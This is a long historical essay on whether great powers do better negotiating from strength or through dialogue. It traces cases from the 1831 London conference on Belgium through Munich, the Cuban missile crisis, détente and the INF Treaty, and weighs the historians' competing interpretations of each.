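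The five powers opened a conference in London on 4 November. Lord Palmerston, who became British foreign secretary later that month, chaired it. He wanted to keep France out of Belgium without a war. In December the powers accepted Belgian independence in principle, and on 20 January 1831 they declared the country permanently neutral and promised not to seek territory or exclusive influence there.

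The French ambassador, Talleyrand, held out two days for some territory. Palmerston wrote that they brought him round "by the same means by which juries become unanimous—by starving". The letter and the protocols appear in *The Neutrality of Belgium* (Fuehr, 1915), a partisan wartime tract useful mainly for such documents.

It took much longer to find terms that the Belgians and the Dutch would both accept. The sequence below follows *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* (2025).

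| Proposal | Main terms | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bases of Separation, January 1831 | Maastricht and Luxembourg go to William | The Dutch welcome it and the Belgians refuse |
| Eighteen Articles, June 1831 | Better terms for Belgium on Luxembourg, debt and river trade | The Belgians accept; William refuses and invades in August |
| Twenty-Four Articles, October 1831 | Belgium gives up Maastricht and much of Limburg | The Belgians accept reluctantly and William refuses |

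The terms turned against Belgium after the Dutch army had beaten the Belgian one, much as bargaining theory would predict. William gained less than he had won on the battlefield because a French army marched in and he withdrew. Britain, whose army was in poor condition, had agreed to the French intervention but insisted that the troops leave afterwards. The French foreign minister asked Belgium for land in return. Palmerston refused, and France settled for the demolition of some border fortresses. Late in 1832 the French drove the Dutch out of the citadel at Antwerp while British and French ships blockaded the Dutch coast, and again the French troops went home. William held out for several more years, and the Treaty of London settled the matter on 19 April 1839.

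Talks changed several decisions here, though seldom without a threat behind them. When the Belgians offered their crown to the French king's second son, Palmerston told Talleyrand that acceptance would be a cause for war, and the king declined. But France could send an army into Belgium twice without starting a European war because the conference, unlike a threat alone, let the other powers know what the army was there to do and when it was supposed to leave. Austria, Prussia and Russia disliked the settlement but signed it in November 1831. Austria did so mainly to stop Britain and France from deciding the matter alone.

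Palmerston used inducements too. Britain had been making payments to Russia on the condition that Belgium and the Netherlands stayed united. He arranged for the payments to continue if the Tsar guaranteed Belgian independence instead. Spangler (1991), in *Force and accommodation in world politics*, considers this mixture of force and concessions typical of nineteenth-century statesmen and thinks American leaders later forgot how to use it.

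The talks with William failed. He thought delay would help him, and the eastern powers encouraged this belief once Russia had crushed the Polish rising. Dialogue among the five powers kept a small war from growing, but it took an army and a blockade to get the Dutch out of Antwerp.

### Why the Concert broke down

The powers had disagreed since 1820 about whether to suppress revolutions in other countries, but they lived with the disagreement for nearly thirty years. Then the revolutions of 1848 drove out Metternich, the Austrian chancellor and the last of the Concert's founders still in office. They also brought in leaders who had less experience of one another and worried more about public opinion at home. Lascurettes regards this as the main cause of the Concert's decline, and the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856 as a symptom of that decline.

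Slantchev puts more weight on Napoleon III of France, who wanted to overturn the settlement of 1815 but could not while Russia defended it. A quarrel over Christian rights in the Ottoman Empire suited him, because the settlement did not cover Ottoman territory and British and Russian interests clashed there. Tsar Nicholas I misjudged his own position. He had helped Austria put down a Hungarian revolt in 1849 and probably expected Austrian support in return.

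Russian troops occupied the Ottoman Empire's Danubian provinces in July 1853. The other four powers drafted a compromise, the Vienna Note, as the Concert had always done. Tsar Nicholas I accepted it, but the Ottoman government demanded changes that he rejected. According to Slantchev, Britain and France were meanwhile working to undermine the Note. The powers could still meet, but Britain and France were no longer willing, as they had been with Belgium, to impose a compromise on the weaker party.

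Accounts differ on whether the Crimean War ended the Concert. EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, says the system worked fairly well until the early 1860s and notes that the war, though deadly, stayed local. But the peace terms barred Russia from keeping a fleet in the Black Sea, the kind of humiliation the powers had previously avoided imposing. Russia stopped defending the settlement and began looking for ways to revise it.

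### Shared rules or the balance of power?

Lascurettes credits the long peace to rules that leaders professed and mostly followed. Diplomacy before 1789 had produced no comparable peace, although eighteenth-century statesmen thought constantly about the balance of power. This period also has the most influence on the results of Wallensteen's count of great-power wars. Slantchev instead credits the borders drawn in 1815, not any improvement in the leaders' character. The leaders had drawn those borders so that almost any expansion would hurt some state, or group of states, strong enough to resist it, and conferences helped those states coordinate.

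His best evidence comes from two rounds of the same dispute. In 1848 Prussia helped the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein in their revolt against Denmark. Russia, backed by Britain and France, warned Prussia off, and Prussia sought an armistice. In 1864, after Russia had lost interest in defending the settlement, Prussia fought Denmark over Schleswig again and took it. The comparison is strong but imperfect, because by 1864 Bismarck was running Prussian policy and Austria was fighting on Prussia's side.

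The balance of power explains Russia's restraint less well. Rendall (2006), in *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*, examines the winter of 1814, when Russia and Prussia were close to war with Austria over Poland and Saxony. Austria's finances were disastrous, many British troops were still in North America, and Britain had not yet promised to fight. Russia had about as good a chance of dominating the continent as it would ever get. But once Tsar Alexander had most of what he wanted in Poland, he pressed Prussia to accept half of Saxony. In 1829 Russia also passed up a chance to bring down the Ottoman Empire. Rendall concludes that the balance restrained France, Prussia and Russia, but that all three also restrained themselves because their leaders were cautious.

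Rendall's view fits the Belgian case best. Palmerston could not have talked France out of Belgium if the French had expected to win a general war. But it also helped that the French king wanted to keep his new throne more than he wanted territory, and that the conference let France give way without admitting defeat.

### Ships for neutrality

By 1900 Germany had the strongest army in Europe and had begun to build a battle fleet. Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral in charge, wanted a fleet large enough that Britain would not risk a battle with it, even if the fleet could not defeat Britain's, and would therefore make concessions to Germany in other matters. This attempt to use strength as leverage failed. Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. It launched a new type of battleship, the *Dreadnought*, in 1906, and in the crisis year of 1909 it authorised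 eight large ships at once. By 1912 Germany was losing the naval race, the best-known arms race of the kind Wallace counted.

In February 1912 the British government sent Richard Haldane, the war minister, to Berlin. He had studied in Germany and spoke the language well. Over a few days he met the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, as well as the Kaiser and Tirpitz. They discussed colonies in Africa and the railway to Baghdad, but the main subject was a new German navy bill, which Britain wanted Germany to drop or shrink. Tirpitz would agree only to build some of the ships more slowly.

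In exchange, Bethmann wanted each country to promise to stay neutral if the other was drawn into a war in which it was not the aggressor. Britain offered a narrower promise, that it would neither make nor join an unprovoked attack on Germany. Each side would have called its own wars defensive, so the German wording could have kept Britain out while Germany defeated France. In April the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, wrote that Britain could not promise to fight for France in all circumstances but would certainly not promise Germany to stay out (quoted in Zagare and Kilgour, 2006, *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence*). Germany went ahead with its navy bill.

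The two governments understood each other well enough, but the concessions they were trading were unequal. A German limit on ships would have saved Britain money, but Britain could outbuild Germany without one. British neutrality might have decided a continental war. The commitment problem also arose again, because nothing would have held a victorious Germany to its naval promises.

Historians disagree about who was to blame for the failure of Haldane's talks. In *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961), Fritz Fischer saw the quest for British neutrality as part of a German bid for mastery of Europe, in which case Haldane could not have found an acceptable deal. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), pointed out that Britain was so far ahead at sea that it had little reason to make concessions. Both can be right. Clark's point counts against the idea that a lead makes talks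 more productive, since Britain's lead allowed it to do without a settlement. The naval race then eased without a treaty. Germany shifted money to its army, and in 1913 Tirpitz said publicly that he could accept a ratio of ten German battleships to sixteen British ones.

### A conference that worked

Later in 1912 Britain and Germany cooperated on a more urgent problem. Serbia and its allies had attacked the Ottoman Empire in October, and Serbian troops soon reached the Adriatic. Austria-Hungary would not tolerate a Serbian port there, and Russia supported Serbia. Austria-Hungary and Russia both took military precautions.

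From December 1912 to August 1913, Grey chaired a conference of ambassadors in London that was much like Palmerston's. The powers created an independent Albania, which kept Serbia away from the sea. They assigned the town of Scutari to Albania, and when Montenegro went on besieging it, they sent warships in April to blockade the Montenegrin coast. Montenegro still took the town later that month. Austria then threatened to attack on its own, and in May Montenegro gave up the town.

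Germany urged restraint on Austria during much of this crisis, and Britain did not want Russia to fight over an Adriatic port. The talks probably changed decisions, because they let Austria win its main demand without a war and gave Russia a reason to stop supporting the Serbian claim. Neither power had to give up anything it considered vital.

But the cooperation had limits. In December 1912 Haldane warned the German ambassador that Britain would not let Germany crush France. The Kaiser was furious and summoned his military chiefs on 8 December. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, wanted war "the sooner the better", and Tirpitz asked for an eighteen-month delay. Fischer later treated this meeting as a decision to start a war in 1914. Many other historians doubt this because few concrete preparations followed.

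Both governments may also have drawn the wrong lesson from this success. Sean Lynn-Jones argued in *Détente and Deterrence* (1986) that improved relations in these years encouraged German leaders to hope that Britain would stay out of a continental war, and encouraged Grey to count on Germany to restrain Austria again.

### July 1914

After the murder of the Austrian heir at Sarajevo on 28 June 1914, Grey tried to repeat what had worked. On 26 July he proposed that the German, French and Italian ambassadors meet him in London to find a settlement between Austria, Serbia and Russia. France and Italy agreed. Bethmann refused the next day, arguing that a conference would amount to putting Austria on trial before a European court. Austria declared war on Serbia on 28 July.

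Grey's proposal was much like his successful one of 1912, but Germany's position had changed. In early July it had promised Austria full support and urged it to act quickly. The two governments wanted to weaken Serbia by force before the other powers could interfere, so a conference that stopped the fighting would have defeated their purpose. Bethmann knew that attacking Serbia might bring in Russia and accepted the risk.

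Critics have long blamed Grey for not saying sooner that Britain would fight. His cabinet was divided, so he could not honestly have promised it. He also faced a problem that any protector of a third state may face. If he promised France full support, France and its ally Russia might refuse to compromise, but if he refused support, Germany might attack. Zagare and Kilgour model his choice as a game between a challenger (Germany), a protégé (France) and a defender (Britain), and use illustrative numbers to show the difficulty.

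Suppose Britain gets 8 if it supports France and Germany backs down, but only 1 if Germany fights. If Britain abandons France, it gets 2 if France remains a friend and 0 if France breaks with it. When Germany is certain to fight, supporting France is worth 1, and abandoning it is worth 2 times the chance that France stays friendly. Britain should therefore support France only if it thinks a break is more likely than not. When everyone can see that this condition holds, Germany expects Britain to fight and makes no demand. Otherwise a British promise is hard to believe, and Britain does best to leave both sides unsure whether it will fight.

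Keeping both sides guessing can restrain an ally and may deter a challenger that fears war. Zagare and Kilgour find that it never deters a challenger that would rather fight than back down, and they put the Germany of 1914 in that category. They reject the political scientist Timothy Crawford's explanation that Grey's policy failed because France and Germany had strong allies elsewhere, since they doubt that Germany would have called off a war with France merely for lack of Austrian help. Their own account has a weak point, though, because they admit that France had no obvious option in July 1914 equivalent to breaking with Britain.

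One piece of evidence suggests that a clear warning could still influence Berlin. On 29 July Grey told the German ambassador that Britain would not stand aside if France were drawn in. That evening, before the warning reached him, Bethmann again asked for British neutrality and offered to take no French territory in Europe in return. After reading Grey's warning, he telegraphed Vienna in the early hours of 30 July to urge mediation. But Austria was already at war, and Russia ordered general mobilisation later that day. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, so its generals would not wait.

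If Fischer was right about German aims, an earlier warning would at most have postponed the war. Clark spreads the responsibility more widely, describing leaders in several capitals who took risks without seeing where they led. If he is right, better communication is more likely to have helped. Bethmann's telegram is slight evidence for Clark's view, because a man set on a European war had no reason to send it. But Bethmann had spent three weeks helping to prevent the talks he now wanted.

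Germany then invaded Belgium, whose neutrality the 1839 treaty bound it to respect. According to *Primary Documents*, an online collection on the First World War, Berlin asked Britain to ignore the "scrap of paper". Britain went to war on 4 August.

### Munich, 1938

In 1938 Adolf Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia where about three million German speakers lived. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, flew to Germany three times in September to talk to him. At the first meeting, Chamberlain accepted in principle that the region could leave Czechoslovakia. At the second, Hitler also demanded that German troops move in almost at once. Britain mobilised its fleet, and Hitler agreed to a conference. On 30 September Britain, France, Germany and Italy signed an agreement at Munich that gave him the territory in stages over ten days. The Czechoslovak government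 was not allowed to take part in the negotiations. The following March, German troops occupied Prague.

Great powers redrew Belgium's borders in London in 1831 and Czechoslovakia's in Munich in 1938, both times without giving the small country a say. In London the powers had first promised to take nothing for themselves, but in Munich they gave the land to Germany, which was threatening war.

Chamberlain thought Hitler's aims were limited to bringing Germans into Germany. After their first meeting he wrote to his sister that Hitler "could be relied upon when he had given his word". He also thought Britain was not ready to fight. His military chiefs had advised that Britain and France could not stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia. They feared heavy bombing of London and expected Italy and Japan to exploit a war. The army could send only two divisions to France, and only a handful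 of fighter squadrons had modern aircraft.

Historians disagree about Chamberlain's main reason for making concessions to Germany. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy, 2008) argues that British leaders understood the German danger and made concessions mainly to gain time for rearmament. By September 1939 most British fighter squadrons had modern aircraft, and a chain of radar stations covered much of the coast. R. A. C. Parker, in *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993), thought Chamberlain was sincerely trying to make a lasting peace and passed over serious alternatives. Chamberlain's letters and his reluctance after Munich to put industry on a war footing support Parker's view.

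Whatever Chamberlain intended, Germany also used the extra year. Williamson Murray argued in *The Change in the European Balance of Power, 1938–1939* (1984) that the Allies would have done better to fight in 1938. Czechoslovakia then had more than thirty divisions and strong border fortifications, and Germany had left only a thin force facing France. The German air force had no bases near enough to bomb Britain effectively, and one of its generals reported in September 1938 that it could not win a decisive victory over Britain. Germany later captured hundreds of Czech tanks, and Czech models equipped three of the ten armoured divisions it sent into France in 1940. Murray is probably right about the military balance, though he could use German records that Chamberlain never saw. France might also have stayed behind its fortifications in 1938, as it did a year later.

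Munich has become the standard warning against negotiating from weakness. Zagare and Kilgour cite it as the classic case of a defender failing to make a believable threat. But Hitler's aims matter as much here as Britain's military strength. In March 1938 he agreed with Konrad Henlein, the leader of the Sudeten Germans, that Henlein should always demand more than the Czechs could grant. In a directive of 30 May he declared his unalterable decision to smash Czechoslovakia by force in the near future. A fair offer on the Sudetenland could not have satisfied him, because he did not want a fair settlement there.

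Better arms would not have corrected Chamberlain's mistaken belief that the German claim had some merit and that Hitler would stop once it was met, so he might well have conceded the same territory from a position of strength. Even a weak Britain might have made the concession safely if Hitler had wanted only what he asked for. Greater strength would have helped most if Britain had also recognised that Hitler wanted more and been willing to fight him over it.

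The concession at Munich did some of the damage that the deterrence model predicts. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that their enemies were "little worms" and that he had seen them at Munich. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press doubted that such memories had much influence on decisions. He found that German leaders judged the Allied threat over Poland mainly by the military balance, which the concession had helped to shift in their favour.

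The talks did change one decision. Hitler had ordered his army to be ready to attack by 1 October 1938, and he called the attack off. He had won without bloodshed, but according to Hjalmar Schacht, president of the German central bank, he complained afterwards that Chamberlain had spoiled his entry into Prague.

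## Case histories from the Cold War

After Munich, few Western leaders wanted to negotiate from weakness. In the 1950s they mostly followed Acheson's approach of building up strength first and leaving serious talks for later. The Cold War is a better test than most because later leaders tried other combinations of strength and dialogue with the same rival, and historians can now read many American and Soviet government records. But it was a single rivalry, and the superpowers never fought each other directly, so it is hard to tell which policies prevented war between them.

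### Strength first, 1950 to 1960

After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States more than tripled its defence budget in three years. The Western allies also planned to rearm West Germany within a European army. On 10 March 1952, when the treaties for this were nearly ready, Stalin proposed reuniting Germany and withdrawing all occupying troops within a year. The Stalin Note, reproduced in the online German history archive GHDI as *Soviet Draft of a German Peace Treaty* (1952), would have let the new state have its own army but barred it from any alliance against a country that had fought Germany in the war. Germany would also have had to accept the borders drawn at Potsdam in 1945, under which it lost its eastern provinces.

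John McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany, called the note a "propaganda blast". His messages to Acheson appear in *Three Telegrams from U.S. High Commissioner John McCloy* (1952). He advised a reply that stressed all-German elections and avoided the treaty terms. But by early May Washington was proposing a meeting with the Soviets in Berlin, and Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, objected. He told McCloy that his cabinet might not let him sign the Western agreements until a meeting had tested whether Moscow was sincere about elections. He also feared that the Soviets might concede enough to justify lengthy negotiations, which would make it impossible to conclude the defence treaties. The allies signed the treaties with him at the end of May, and the meeting never took place.

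Ruggenthaler (2012), in *Neutrality for Germany or Stabilizing the Eastern Bloc?*, concluded from Soviet archives that the West had missed no opportunity, because Stalin had decided to absorb East Germany into his bloc long before the Western reply arrived and used the note as cover. A German review on the website of the historian Rolf Steininger, *Ruggenthaler Stalin Note*, says this research explains much about the note's origins but points out that Ruggenthaler could not see every file. Ruggenthaler is probably right, but Western leaders could not read Stalin's files in 1952, and some of Adenauer's advisers thought Stalin was sincere. Western leaders might have learned more from a meeting, but it would have caused a delay that Stalin wanted.

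Western reluctance to negotiate continued after Stalin's death. The New Statesman, a left-wing British weekly, later complained that Acheson's view still dominated the main Western foreign offices. By its account, Acheson thought that if public opinion forced the West to negotiate, it should take positions that ruled out serious bargaining.

Coral Bell, as quoted in Kirkus Reviews, judged that over the decade the policy had left the West with a negotiating position "much inferior" to the one it had in 1950. The growth of Soviet nuclear forces supports her judgment. In 1950 the Soviet Union had a handful of atomic bombs and no good way to deliver them to American cities. By 1960 it had hydrogen bombs and had tested intercontinental missiles. In November 1958 Khrushchev, Stalin's eventual successor, felt confident enough to give the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin. Putting off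 talks until one is stronger makes sense only if one's relative strength is growing, and the West's nuclear advantage was shrinking.

Defenders of the policy can reply that it achieved its purpose, which was to secure Western Europe. No Soviet army attacked a NATO member, West Germany joined the alliance in May 1955, and Khrushchev let his Berlin deadline pass. Six days after West Germany joined, the Soviet Union signed a treaty withdrawing its troops from Austria in return for Austrian neutrality, so a stronger West did not make every agreement impossible.

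Both judgements can be true, because Bell measured bargaining power and her critics measure safety. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody knows whether Stalin would have attacked a weaker Western Europe, or what he would have conceded in 1950 to a West willing to bargain. Kirkus Reviews also noted that Bell proposed little as an alternative.

### Cuba, October 1962

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, partly to protect Fidel Castro's government and partly to offset the American lead in long-range missiles. On 22 October John F. Kennedy revealed their presence on television, announced a naval blockade and demanded that Khrushchev remove them.

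The two leaders then had to bargain by letter and radio. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The letter took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. Before Kennedy had answered, Radio Moscow broadcast a tougher message that also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers could not tell whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or lost control of his government. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled giving his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle.

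On 27 October events began to move faster than the two governments could communicate. A Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval. The crews of American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had told Moscow that such charges were a signal to surface, but the submarine's officers apparently never received that message.

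That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met Dobrynin. He said the United States needed an answer the next day. He also said the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months, provided the Soviets never presented their removal as part of a deal. The next morning Khrushchev announced over the radio that he would withdraw the missiles.

This was the firm-but-flexible diplomacy that Huth associated with successful deterrence, although here the aim was to reverse a move already made. It is less clear how much the flexibility mattered. In *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali used Soviet records to show that Khrushchev had already told his colleagues they must retreat when Dobrynin's report of the Turkish concession arrived. The concession probably made the retreat easier and quicker without causing it. Kennedy was also more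 flexible than he looked, because he had prepared a way to accept a public trade through the United Nations if the private offer failed.

Strength clearly mattered in the Cuban missile crisis, though six of Kennedy's senior advisers doubted that nuclear superiority mattered. In a joint statement in Time in 1982, they attributed the outcome to American conventional superiority around Cuba. The United States could blockade or invade the island, and the Soviet Union could do little there to stop it.

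Because Washington kept the Turkish concession secret, the public took the crisis as proof that a determined president need not give anything up. Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen admitted only in 1989 that he had edited the explicit deal out of Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, so a generation of politicians learned about bargaining from an incomplete example. Soon after the crisis, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told McCloy that the Americans would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again, and Moscow spent the rest of the decade catching up in long-range missiles. It might have done so anyway, since the programme was already under way.

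### Kennedy's experiment, 1963

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere unless another country did so first. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. Khrushchev praised the speech and said he would halt production of strategic bombers. At the United Nations, the Soviets stopped objecting to sending observers to Yemen, and the Americans stopped objecting to full status for Hungary's delegation. The two governments agreed on a hotline in June and a partial test ban by August, and Kennedy approved a wheat sale in the autumn.

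The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a test of a theory much like Osgood's GRIT. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), he argued that initial gestures lowered hostility, which made negotiated agreements possible. The Soviets answered nearly every American move and did not exploit any of them.

Etzioni admitted that many of the gestures involved little sacrifice. The United States had already tested more weapons than the Soviet Union and needed time to study the results, while Khrushchev's bombers may have been due for retirement. This is a weak objection, because Kydd's theory recommends starting with small sacrifices when trust is low. A stronger objection is that Khrushchev had other reasons to want better relations in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and his quarrel with China became public that summer. Kennedy's death in November also ended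 the experiment before a new dispute could test it.

Kennedy made these gestures when the United States had a large nuclear lead and he had recently succeeded in the Cuban missile crisis. He risked little if the Soviets ignored one, and few Americans could now call him soft.

### Détente and why it frayed

By 1969, when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened, the Soviet Union had nearly as many long-range missiles as the United States and was still building more. The two countries therefore first agreed to limit these weapons as the American lead was disappearing. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972.

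- The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two sites, with 100 interceptors at each, for shooting down incoming missiles. Neither could then protect its whole country against retaliation, so neither needed many more missiles to be sure of getting through.
- A five-year interim agreement, known as SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers. The United States could keep 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Both could put more missiles on submarines if they retired old ones.

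Supporters of negotiating from strength point out that Moscow had shown little interest in limiting missile defences in 1967 and became keener once the United States began to build its own. This is a fair example of a bargaining chip working, but it worked because Nixon was willing to trade the American defences away, which is different from keeping a lead.

Each side was also trying to work out whether the other was serious. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, quotes a conversation from March 1972 in which the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told Nixon that the Soviet delegation was drinking less and keeping more normal hours. Smith could make this comparison because the delegations had been meeting for years.

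Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wanted to use the talks to do more than limit weapons. Under his policy of linkage, the United States would make progress on arms and trade depend on Soviet restraint elsewhere, especially in Vietnam and the Middle East. It is doubtful that this worked. Two weeks before the Moscow summit, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours. North Vietnam was a Soviet ally, but Brezhnev wanted the agreements enough to receive Nixon anyway. He did not, however, force North Vietnam to accept American terms.

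In Moscow the leaders also signed a set of Basic Principles that renounced efforts to gain "unilateral advantage" at each other's expense, but the two sides understood this differently. In *Détente and Confrontation* (1985), Raymond Garthoff, who had served on the SALT delegation, argued that American leaders hoped to manage the Soviet Union's emergence as an equal power, while Soviet leaders thought equality entitled them to the same freedom of action the Americans enjoyed. So each side saw the other's conduct in the Middle East in 1973 and in Angola in 1975 as cheating. More frequent talks might have exposed the misunderstanding earlier, but they would not have removed the conflict of interest in Angola.

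Linkage also became hard to control once Congress took it up. The Jackson–Vanik amendment denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms until it let its citizens emigrate freely. Moscow rejected both the condition and the trade agreement, and the number of Jews it allowed to leave fell sharply. Meanwhile, SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and each superpower's stock of strategic warheads at least doubled during the 1970s. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed a second treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay ratifying the treaty.

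Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, argue that these years prove restraint does not work. They quote Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, on Soviet spending: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." They found virtually no evidence that American restraint led others to hold back. Their work helps correct the belief that Soviet programmes merely followed American ones, but their conclusion goes too far. When George H. W. Bush withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons in September 1991 without waiting for a treaty, Gorbachev announced similar steps within about a week. Both sides also kept to the ABM limits for most of thirty years, apart from a large Soviet radar in Siberia that violated them. In the 1970s, negotiated restraint worked better than unilateral restraint, although it covered only what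 the agreements specified.

### Able Archer, November 1983

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were worse in the autumn of 1983 than they had been for twenty years. In March Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend the United States against ballistic missiles. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. The United States was about to deploy new Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet targets in minutes. Soviet intelligence officers abroad had been under orders since 1981 to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack.

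From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a headquarters exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons using new message procedures. Soviet commanders raised the alert of some air units in East Germany and Poland and had nuclear bombs loaded on aircraft. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, saw signs of this but advised against raising the alert on his own side. The exercise ended as planned.

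American officials have never agreed on how dangerous this was. An intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not believed war was imminent and that some of the alarm was propaganda. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the evidence and thought the estimate had greatly understated the danger. Its report, secret until 2015, found that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" without meaning to.

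More recent research has again cast doubt on the danger. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used East European archives to argue that Warsaw Pact intelligence knew the exercise well, recognised it as one, and never expected an attack that week. Miles seems right that little evidence supports the popular story of a world minutes from war. But loading bombs on some aircraft is still a serious act. Commanders who were nearly sure they were watching an exercise might have ordered it as a precaution, and an accident or false report could then have mattered a great deal. Few papers from the top of the Soviet government in those days are open, so nobody can settle the question completely.

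Reagan, at least, took Soviet fear seriously. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to do so, without being soft on them. His diagnosis fit the spiral model, although he was still following a policy of deterrence. Reassuring the Soviets became harder a few days later, when the first Pershing IIs arrived and the Soviet delegation responded by walking out of the talks on medium-range missiles.

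### From Reagan's speech to the INF Treaty

In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan named realism, strength and dialogue as the guides for American policy toward the Soviet Union. He said that America's recovered strength made it possible to negotiate. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates a change of policy to this speech and links the change partly to the war scare. Others see more continuity. Reagan had written a personal letter to Brezhnev in 1981, and a secret directive of January 1983 already combined pressure with negotiation.

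The speech had little immediate effect. Yuri Andropov, then the Soviet leader, was dying, and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, was also ill. In January 1985, Moscow agreed to reopen arms talks while the Pershings were still in place. Chernenko died that March, and the talks began the day after Mikhail Gorbachev replaced him.

Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. They argued for hours about SDI and settled almost nothing, but agreed to meet again. In their joint statement they declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and promised not to seek military superiority. Some of Reagan's officials would have found that promise hard to reconcile with their idea of strength.

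At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in outline to halve their strategic weapons, and by the second afternoon they were discussing the abolition of all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that research on SDI, the American missile defense program, stay in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused but offered to share the finished system. According to the records of the meeting, Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share oil equipment or dairy machinery. This was a commitment problem, since no promise by Reagan could have bound the president in office when the system was ready.

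At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to agreement on medium-range missiles. The talks collapsed, which looked like a disaster at the time, but fourteen months later the two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

| Date | Position on medium-range missiles |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan offers to cancel the new American missiles if the Soviets scrap all of theirs; Moscow refuses |
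| November 1983 | The first Pershing IIs reach West Germany and the Soviets leave the talks |
| October 1986 | Both leaders accept none in Europe and 100 warheads each elsewhere, but Gorbachev ties this to SDI |
| February 1987 | Gorbachev drops the tie to SDI |
| July 1987 | Gorbachev accepts a worldwide ban that also covers shorter-range missiles |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty in Washington |

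The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By its deadline in 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and sites, and inspectors visited to check the lists, watch the missiles being destroyed and confirm that bases had closed. Earlier Soviet governments had regarded inspection on their soil as legalised spying. Inspectors could make short-notice visits for thirteen years. Each country also kept a permanent team at the gate of one of the other's missile plants, the Americans at Votkinsk in the Urals and the Soviets at Magna in Utah.

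### Why did Moscow make the concessions?

The table seems to support negotiating from strength. The Soviets accepted more or less what Reagan had offered in 1981, and they gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Without the Pershings, the United States would have had nothing comparable to trade. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had removed a pistol from his country's head. According to notes of a discussion in the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, he warned colleagues just before Reykjavik that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that economic decline gave any Soviet leader strong reasons to retreat.

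The American build-up explains the timing of Soviet concessions less well. Andropov faced the same missiles in 1983 and walked out of the arms talks. American military budgets stopped growing in real terms after 1985, and Congress was cutting Reagan's requests for SDI, yet Gorbachev's largest concessions came in 1987 and 1988. The slow decline of the Soviet economy explains why some retreat was likely, but not why Gorbachev chose to open missile plants to inspectors when he could have kept a smaller, cheaper arsenal closed to them.

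Gorbachev had come to think that security had to be mutual, and Soviet scientists who had spent years talking to Western colleagues helped persuade him that the country could live with SDI. Matthew Evangelista traces these Track 2 talks in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). They seem to have influenced a decision that summits had failed to settle. In December 1988 Gorbachev went further and told the United Nations that he would cut his forces by 500,000 men without asking for anything in return. It is hard to imagine Andrei Gromyko, the veteran foreign minister he had moved aside in 1985, doing the same.

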